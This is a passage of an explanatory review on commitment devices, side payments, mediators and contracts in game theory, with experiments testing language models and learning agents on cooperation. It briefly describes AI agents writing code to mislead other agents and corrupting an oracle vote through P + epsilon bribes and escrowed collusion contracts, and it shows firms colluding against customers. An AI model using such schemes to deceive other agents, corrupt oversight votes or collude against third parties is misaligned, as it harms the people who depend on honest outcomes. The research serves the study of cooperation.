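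With three or more players, the results are much more favourable. A player can commit herself to an action by promising a very large sum, M, to each of the others if she does anything else. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this commitment by promising to return M. With three players, he would have to give back 2M after receiving only M. Any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game can therefore be an equilibrium once players make suitable offers.

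Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third player who holds their deposits but takes no action in the game. However, other equilibria may exist, and in a group of n players, n − 1 acting together can undo the remaining player's commitment.

*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead restricts the offers players can make. A player can promise money to another only on condition that the recipient follows an agreed strategy, and an escrow can hold the money until the game ends. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player promises the other 0.4 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. A player who defects alone gains 0.4 from the game but loses the 0.4 the other promised, and so ends up no better off.

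Greed is 0.4 in this game and fear is 0.2, so cooperation would break down under Jackson and Wilkie's rules. Liu and colleagues' arrangement is stable in a weaker sense. No player gains by cutting her promised payments alone, or by changing her action alone once the payments are in place, but in some games she could gain by doing both. Liu and colleagues give a two-player game in which no set of payments makes the best outcome a Nash equilibrium when players can change both their payments and their actions.

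### Promises before a majority vote

Committee members can also promise to pay one another depending on how the vote turns out. *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2023) analyses such promises. In one example, three members vote by majority rule on a reform worth 2 to each of two members and -3 to the third, so the committee gains 1 overall.

Without promises, the reform passes by two votes to one. But the opponent would gain 3 if it failed, while each supporter gains 2 if it passes, so he can offer one of them slightly more than 2 to help defeat it. The supporters can prevent this by each promising him 1 if the reform passes. He then loses only 1 from the reform and each supporter gains 1, so he would pay at most 1 to defeat it, and a supporter would want more than that to change sides. The reform passes, he still votes against it, and the supporters pay him a total of 2.

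Unlike the penalties in the prisoner's dilemma, these payments really fall due. They are the price of making the majority hold together.

Each supporter also has a reason to withdraw her promise. If nobody has offered money for defeating the reform, withdrawing saves her 1 and the reform still passes. But if both supporters withdraw, the opponent can again buy one of their votes. Lazrak and Zhang prove that this game has no Nash equilibrium when members can withdraw promises freely.

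A set of promises is stable if no group of members can do better by jointly changing their promises. If a member can't reduce a promise without the recipient's consent, a stable set always exists, whatever majority the committee requires, and the reform passes whenever its total benefits exceed its total costs. Lazrak and Zhang attribute this restriction to norms of cooperation, but an escrow that releases money only with the recipient's agreement would have the same effect. They are less sure that a stable set exists when promises depend on how individuals vote, as a P + epsilon promise does.

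Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, proves that a stable arrangement that maximises the total payoff always exists under a unanimity rule. In one example, five agents stay with a default plan unless all of them vote for an alternative. The alternative would give one agent 8 more than the default, three others would lose 2, 1 and 1, and the last is indifferent. The agent who gains promises the losers exactly what they would lose, and everyone votes for the alternative. For other voting rules, Kavner only narrows down which groups could upset an arrangement.

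### Programs, mediators and conditional commitments

Players can also cooperate without fines or payments if each can make her action depend on what the others have committed to do. In general, this makes cooperation an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

In a program equilibrium, a concept that Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this permits cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 2 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1 because the opponent's program then defects.

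The program isn't a dominant choice, however, because the best program depends on what the other player submits. If the other player has written the same rule with a different variable name, the two programs don't match and both defect, so a player would do better to submit an exact copy of the other's version. "Always defect" is also an equilibrium, since nobody can get more than 1 against it. The players still have to coordinate, although they now have a good outcome to coordinate on.

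FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. The other program's code doesn't have to match its own. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. The FairBots can prove this, so by Löb's theorem they can prove P, and both cooperate.

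FairBot isn't dominant either. Against a program that always cooperates, it earns 2, while a program that always defects earns 3.

Programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure on her own. This includes very unequal outcomes, so the players may disagree about which to aim for. In practice, they may also be unable to predict what one another's programs will do. No general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave, and modern AI systems mostly consist of millions of numbers that other agents can't interpret. Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as readable code and use language models to interpret one another's. Agents would then have an informed guess instead of a proof, and a player could try to write code that misleads the reader.

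A mediator is a third party that chooses for players who delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating gives a player the mutual cooperation payoff of 2 instead of at most the mutual defection payoff of 1. If the other player doesn't, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, like signing a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs.

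This works because the mediator can fall back on defecting, which is dominant in the original game. Many games have no dominant action. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's game with a fast and a slow machine, a mediator could toss a coin to decide who gets the fast one, giving each player 5 on average. If only one player delegates, the mediator could assign her the fast machine. The other player would then get at most 4, so it is an equilibrium for both to delegate. But a player who expects the other to choose the fast machine without delegating would get 3 by delegating and 4 by choosing the slow machine herself.

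Liu and colleagues prove that a mediator who can make binding offers can support the outcome with the highest total payoff in any game with finitely many actions. Each player either accepts both her payment and her instructions or declines both. A player who declines must expect the others to treat her as badly as they can. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this threat may not be credible, because the others may not want to carry it out.

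The two players can also propose deals to each other without a mediator. In a scheme from *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014), each player names the actions both should take, a payment between them, and a backup action. The deal is binding if the proposals match. Otherwise, each player takes her backup action. In the prisoner's dilemma, with defection as the backup, the players can agree to cooperate with any payment of up to 1 in either direction. Every such deal is an equilibrium, so players who both want to cooperate could still fail to do so by naming different payments.

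Conditional commitments apply a similar idea to larger groups. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023), by Heitzig and co-authors, argues that the Paris Agreement has been ineffective partly because most countries' pledges are unconditional, which lets large polluters free-ride. It proposes that countries instead make binding commitments that depend on one another's. The proposal is modeled on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states agree to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once the member states control a majority of electors. A country risks little by committing first, because it has to act only if enough others do.

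In the three-player public good, each player could commit to contribute if both of the others do. All three commitments then take effect, and each player gets 1.5. Anyone who refuses gets 1, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of the players instead commit to contribute if at least one other player does, their commitments trigger each other. This weaker condition lets the third player exploit them, because she gets 2 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. Her best commitment therefore depends on theirs, so she has no dominant strategy.

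### What AI agents would need

In simulations, agents can't break a contract, because the program running the game deducts the penalty from their rewards. AI agents outside a simulation would need four things to make the same kind of contract.

The agents need assets they can lose. A deposit deters an agent only if it exceeds the most the agent could gain by defecting, which can be a large sum in long games. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem allows for penalties as large as the most an agent could earn over the whole game, which is 100 times the largest reward for a single step if the agent discounts each step by 1%. The loss must also matter to the agent. An AI agent will often spend its owner's money, and if its goals don't depend on that money, a fine won't change what it does. The owner may then have to replace or retrain it.

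An agent that puts up a full deposit can make a single deal with strangers, because the money is there even if they never see the agent again. An agent that relies on its reputation instead needs a lasting identity, so that it can't discard its name and start afresh. Identity also matters for counting signatures. When a contract takes effect after 50 agents sign, the members need to know that one operator hasn't signed under 30 names without putting up any money.

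**Observable actions.** To make cooperation a dominant strategy, a contract has to punish defectors individually. Christoffersen and colleagues show that agents need not see one another's actions directly if the resulting state of the world reveals who deviated. If the three players in the public goods game can see only the total contribution, they could still agree that all of them will pay a fine of 1 when it falls short of 3. When the other two contribute, a player gets 1.5 by contributing and 1 by keeping her money, so full contribution is an equilibrium. But if one of the others keeps his money, she pays the fine whatever she does and is better off keeping hers too, so contributing is not dominant.

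Contracts among agents need an enforcer. A court can enforce contracts between the people or companies that own the agents. A smart contract can enforce an agreement between the agents directly, but it needs an oracle to report whether an agent cleaned up a river or kept a secret. If the oracle relies on a vote like SchellingCoin's, an agent that has broken its word could try to corrupt the vote with a P + epsilon promise.

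### Agreements against outsiders

The same contracts work just as well for players who cooperate at somebody else's expense. Jackson and Wilkie consider two firms that sell the same product and compete on price. Normally each undercuts the other until neither makes a profit. Suppose they could make 100 between them by charging the monopoly price. Each firm promises to pay the other 50 if it undercuts while the other keeps its price high. A firm that cuts its price slightly then earns nearly 100 but pays out 50, which leaves it no better off than if it had kept its price high and earned half the monopoly profit. Both firms therefore keep their prices high, so customers pay more, and the firms never have to make the promised payments.

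Offers between two firms are less effective if the firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, with numbers chosen for convenience, each firm makes 100 by competing, and together they could make 225 as a monopoly. But either firm could make at least 180 by paying the other to stay out of the market. They can't both have 180 out of 225, so the collusive agreement fails. With three or more identical firms, the large mutual penalties described above make collusion possible again.

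*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) examines what happens when players, such as bidders in an auction, let their learning programs pay one another. These payments don't always produce a perfect cartel. In first-price auctions, where the highest bidder pays what she bid, some group of bidders may be able to do better through a different agreement than they do in the equilibrium with payments.

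Voters in a scheme like SchellingCoin could attack it without a sponsor by signing a contract with each other. Suppose 50 of the 99 voters have bet on a false answer. They draw up a contract that takes effect only when all 50 have signed. Each signer puts slightly more than 10 in escrow and forfeits it if she votes truthfully. Voting for the false answer is then strictly dominant for every signer, so all 50 vote for it and get their deposits back. The other 49 do best by voting the same way.

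## Experiments with learning agents and language models

A well-designed contract makes cooperating a dominant strategy for agents who have signed it. Experiments can test whether real AI agents would write, sign and act on such a contract. Most recent ones use language models, while earlier ones used agents that learn by trial and error.

### CoopEval's four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues ran the broadest comparison and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Six language models played four games, two of which have appeared above: the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public good in which the group multiplies contributions by 1.5. The other two were these:

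- **The traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the dearer one earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other until both charge 2.
- **A trust game.** An investor decides whether to hand over more money, while the recipient decides whether to share the returns. Keeping the returns is strictly dominant for the recipient, so an investor who sees this hands over nothing more.

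Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels so that it couldn't simply recall the name of the game. Every combination of models played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

The newer models almost always defected when nothing was added to the games, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed to the public good only about 20% of the time.

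Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players met again and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent record. A longer version of the record also covered the partner's earlier partners, and theirs in turn. Mediation let players delegate to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance.

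The models wrote the contracts themselves, in four steps:

1. Each model proposes a contract, which lists payments between the players for particular actions. The payments must cancel out, so no money enters from outside.
2. Every model votes for as many of the proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Each model accepts or rejects the winning contract.
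4. The models play the game.

The players vote on which deal is offered, so cooperation can't fail merely because they named different deals. The models chose their mediator by the same kind of vote.

To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Average payoff, equal mix of models | Average payoff after selection |
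|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best, although their margin of error slightly overlaps with mediation's.

The last column gives the results of a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever model earns more. The models start with equal shares of the population, and the better earners gain share over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this drives out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. Adding a mechanism instead drives out the models that use it badly, and cooperation becomes almost universal. No model changes how it plays during the simulation, so the result doesn't show that a badly performing model would learn to cooperate.

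A model's success also depends on which other models it plays with. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the equal mix of models but almost the lowest after selection.

### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers any game with a Nash equilibrium that is worse for every player than some other outcome. In such a game, mediation and contracts can each support the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the players are likely enough to keep playing, repetition can also do this, and so can reputation with the longer record.

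In the proof, everyone follows the better plan under the threat that if anyone deviates, everyone reverts to the bad equilibrium. Consider the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of another round after each one, as in the experiment. A player who always cooperates with a partner who does the same expects a total of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. If she defects at once, she gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + 4 = 7. With these payoffs, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least one half.

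This is weaker than dominance. A player whose partner always defects does best by always defecting too, so universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. The theorem also does not distinguish between the mechanisms, so it can't explain why contracts recovered 80% of the possible gain while the longer reputation record recovered only 23%.

Contracts can make cooperation dominant once the players have accepted them. Tewolde and colleagues found that 94% of the models' proposals would have made cooperation weakly dominant in the public goods game, and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, and every model except Claude proposed such contracts between 50% and 67% of the time.

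A group needs only one good proposal, and in most settings at least one won approval from every player 70% to 90% of the time. The players then accepted the winning proposal even more often. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had more trouble with mediation because they often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen.

Dominance is also useful only if agents act on it. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o identified an action as dominant but still chose at random between its options to "stay unpredictable".

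Some models gained more from contracts than others. In the equal mix, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than a player gets when everyone cooperates, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. The contracts raised the total payoff, but a good bargainer could still take more than an equal share. After selection, Gemini's average fell to 1.00.

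The most directly relevant result for threshold games comes from a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues added as a check. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to reach the better of its two equilibria. Every mechanism fixed this except contracts, which didn't work for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They suspect that contracts are too complicated for less capable models.

In a later essay, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily a model can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas a reputation system requires each player to interpret a history. The records support this. Under reputation, models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their decisions, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde cautions that the study tested one or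 two versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with agreed rules for judging past behaviour might do much better.

The essay also describes a follow-up on the superrational idea that players should cooperate with others who think as they do. Language models generally cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them. But random similarity scores had nearly the same effect as scores from a meaningful test, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. A sponsor or another player could exploit agents that cooperate on such weak grounds.

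### Promises and contracts on a board

CoopEval's contracts take effect automatically once the players accept them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares enforced contracts with promises that a player can break.

The test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a board of 16 squares. Most squares are red or blue, and a player must spend a chip of the matching colour to enter one. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. A player scores 20 for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip left over, but scores nothing without reaching it.

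On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish alone. On another 20, neither can finish without two of the other's chips. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help.

In the main version, the players can't swap chips directly. Each can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves, but may refuse when the time comes. These are the results without contracts, with joint reward measured as a share of the highest possible total:

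| Model | Promised payments not made | Joint reward | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 43% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 71% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 26% |

Overall, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments, either by choice or because they had run out of the right chips. Broken promises weren't the only obstacle to finishing, since Llama 4 Scout broke more than twice as many as GPT-4.1 and still finished far more often.

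Each model played only against a copy of itself, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board once per treatment. Qwen-3-30B's 94% therefore applies only to play against another Qwen-3-30B, and the results don't show how Claude Haiku, which almost always kept its word, would fare against a partner that almost never does. CoopEval's mixed groups are a better guide to such pairings.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

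- **A coded trading contract** lists the squares each player will pay for on the other's behalf. The program transfers the chips automatically, and a player who can't pay scores zero.
- **A plain-language trading contract** covers the same kind of deal, but the only record is the negotiation itself. Another language model rereads it every turn and decides whether it covers the move.
- **A points contract** transfers up to 20 points when a player reaches the goal.

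The coded trading contract raised the average joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89. On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

The plain-language contract lowered that figure to 46%. Its terms were no worse, since players agreed to pay for about 1.3 squares each under both kinds of trading contract. Each player needed two, so they still had to make further deals during the game. Players with plain-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these deals as players with coded ones. They also cited the existing contract as a reason for 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% under coded contracts. An incomplete contract can therefore leave players worse off than having no contract if they treat it as complete.

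### When one player doesn't need the other

On the unequal boards, Red can score 70 alone and Blue scores nothing alone, but together they can score 140. Suppose Blue needs one red chip and offers to pay for two of Red's moves in return. If Red's route can cross two blue squares, Red ends up with 75 and Blue with 65, so both gain. Without contracts, no model reached a result on these boards that left both players better off than playing alone.

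Coded trading contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. In 49% of the agreements on these boards, the two players promised to pay for the same number of squares, although Red could have asked for more. A Red player who cared only about its own score had little reason to sign such a deal. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't work out a profitable contract and the new route it would open at the same time, so they settled for an even exchange.

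The points contract needs no such planning, and its terms were much less equal. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player stood to receive points from the other. Red's best tactic was a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which gained it an average of 7.4 points. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theory, whoever proposes a contract has this advantage, but here Red has it because it can walk away.

### A stag hunt with corrupted reports

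Both benchmarks focus on games in which players have a reason to defect. *Be Careful Who You Trust*, from September 2026, tests a threshold game in which players mainly have to trust one another. In the main setting, five copies of a language model play a stag hunt that succeeds if at least three of them choose Stag. A Stag player gets 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a Hare player always gets 2.

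The copies choose in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones reported. Before play, the experimenters secretly mark some players as corrupted. Whenever a corrupted player chooses, the program reverses its action and has the same model write a justification for the reversed action. Later players see only the reversed action, which is also the one that counts.

| Players whose actions are reversed | Hunts that would succeed on the original choices | Hunts that succeed |
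|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse comes directly from the program reversing players' choices. If all five players choose Stag and the program reverses three of those choices, only two Stags remain and the hunt fails. The models also became more cautious. An honest player was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag when all the earlier reports were Stag than when none were.

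A simple rule accounts for much of this. Stag is worth choosing if there is at least a 50% chance that two or more of the other four choose it. If each chooses Stag independently with the same probability, that probability has to be at least about 39%. Rules of this type, which estimate the probability from the public reports, matched the models' choices 83% to 85% of the time across seven models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest fit, they matched only about 62% of the time.

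The models cooperated often partly because their instructions told each one that its goal was to help the group reach the best equilibrium. CoopEval's models, which were told to maximise their own points, had more trouble with a stag hunt. The study also didn't test the five-player setting without corruption, so it can't show how much worse the models did than they would have with honest reports.

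This experiment involves no payments, but it shows a risk of making promises in a threshold game. Even if all players follow the intended strategy, they can miss the threshold if something goes wrong between their decisions and the count.

### How models answer the button question

Most people who answered Tim Urban's poll chose the risky blue button over the safe red one. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, put the question to 22 language models, asking each about 30 times. Lenta.ru's *Большинство ИИ готовы уничтожить человечество ради себя. Это показал простой филосовский тест*, a Russian news article, gives his results. A selection:

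| Model | Chose blue |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3 Max and five others | 0% |

Fifteen of the 22 models chose red more often than blue. If each model had the same number of votes, about 34% of the votes would be blue, so blue would lose and the blue voters would die. Everyone would live if the voters were all copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or all copies of Grok 4, so the danger comes from mixing models that each coordinate well with copies of themselves.

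Thirty answers are too few to separate models with similar scores. Even the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 could be due to chance. Kulveit also warned that his request for a one-word final answer may signal a test to the models and make their answers more mechanical.

The wording matters even more than the choice of model. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two descriptions of the same vote, 20 times each. One said outright that anyone who chooses option A will survive, and that anyone who chooses B will die if less than half choose B. The other said that B-choosers will die if most people choose A, and that everyone will survive if most choose B. These are the shares of answers that were B, the equivalent of blue:

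| Models | Safety of A stated outright | Safety of A left to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |
| All 82 models | 4% | 69% |

The Claude models declined to give a valid answer more than a quarter of the time. Their valid answers were all A under one wording and all B under the other.

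Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as differing in whether they use an individual or a cooperative framing. It may matter as much that the wording that produced 4% includes the statement that A is safe whatever happens, which is nearly the whole argument for dominance. With the other wording, the model has to work that out itself, and the instruction to answer with a single letter gives it little room to do so. Wang and Zhang also propose that isolation makes models more sensitive to wording, but they didn't test a version in which the models could talk to one another.

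Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, reports that models that answer quickly often choose blue, while those that reason at length more often choose red and cite dominance. He attributes this to training on mathematics and programming, which rewards models for ignoring the story and solving the formal problem. He thinks the answer should depend mostly on who else is voting, since more people die in an evenly split vote than in a clear win for either side.

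If he is right about the pattern, conditional promises should work best on the models that reason most. A model that presses red because red is dominant should press blue once a sponsor has made blue dominant. The same reasoning would make it easy to manipulate with a P + epsilon attack.

### Agents that learn from their rewards

Language models can read a contract and reason about it, whereas agents trained by reinforcement learning have to learn its value from the rewards they receive. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested reinforcement learning agents in simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. When contracts were available, standard learning algorithms found behaviour that was good for the whole group.

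Such agents can easily reject a good contract because they have never learned to play well under it. A 2024 version of the work, with Haupt as first author, addresses this by training the agents under many contracts before they negotiate.

Wyse and colleagues point out that the agents in this line of work chose only a number within a fixed type of contract, such as the size of a fine. Yocum and colleagues extended the approach to the video game Minecraft in 2023, still by adjusting the agents' rewards. In CT-Bench and CoopEval, language models negotiate the terms in words or write the contracts themselves. This is harder and closer to what agents would have to do outside a simulation.

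Zhang, Farina and colleagues showed in 2023 that a sponsor also has to pay to steer agents that learn from their rewards, even when the target is already an equilibrium. The 99-player game illustrates why.

Suppose each player starts by defecting 1% of the time. After every round, she multiplies her odds of defecting by e^(0.1d), where d is how much more defecting would have paid than the other action. CoopEval's selection process uses the same type of rule, with the same rate of 0.1. If the sponsor promises 11 to each defector when the attack fails, d is only 1 at first. It takes about 45 rounds before most players defect, and until then the attack keeps failing and the sponsor has to pay the defectors. He pays about 6,600 in total, although the same promise costs nothing when players can work out the equilibrium in advance.

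A larger promise has a lower expected cost. If he offers 110, d is 100 in the first round and the odds of defecting rise about 22,000-fold. He can expect to pay one early defector 110, after which nearly everyone defects and he owes nothing more. However, his exposure rises from 539 to 5,390.

These figures depend on the learning rule. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also covers players who respond much more slowly. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* followed in 2024 and replaced the outside sponsor with payments between the learners.

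### The promise nobody has tested

None of these experiments offers AI agents a promise like Miller's, which has to be paid only if it fails to move the group, and there appears to be no published test of such a promise. The closest evidence comes from the Kleros pilot and the experiments on refund bonuses, which had human participants.

The five-player stag hunt would make a convenient test. Suppose the players choose simultaneously, and a sponsor promises slightly more than 2 to everyone who chooses Stag if the hunt fails:

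| Others who choose Stag | Hare | Stag, no promise | Stag, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2 | 0 | Slightly above 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Stag is now strictly dominant, and the sponsor pays nothing if everyone chooses it. The most he can owe is slightly more than 4, when two players choose Stag. He would owe the same amount in the corrupted version if the program reversed three of the five actions, because the hunt would fail even when all five players chose Stag, and he would have to pay the two players whose choices were not reversed.

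An experimenter could also make the opposite promise, of slightly more than 2 to each Hare player if the hunt succeeds. This has the same gap as the original P + epsilon promise, because a player who expects exactly two others to choose Stag still does better by joining them. Her choice makes the hunt succeed and she gets 4 instead of 2. Three Stags and two Hares is therefore an equilibrium alongside "all Hare". Testing language models with this offer would show whether they account for the pivotal case or treat Hare as always better, as it appears in the two-row table.
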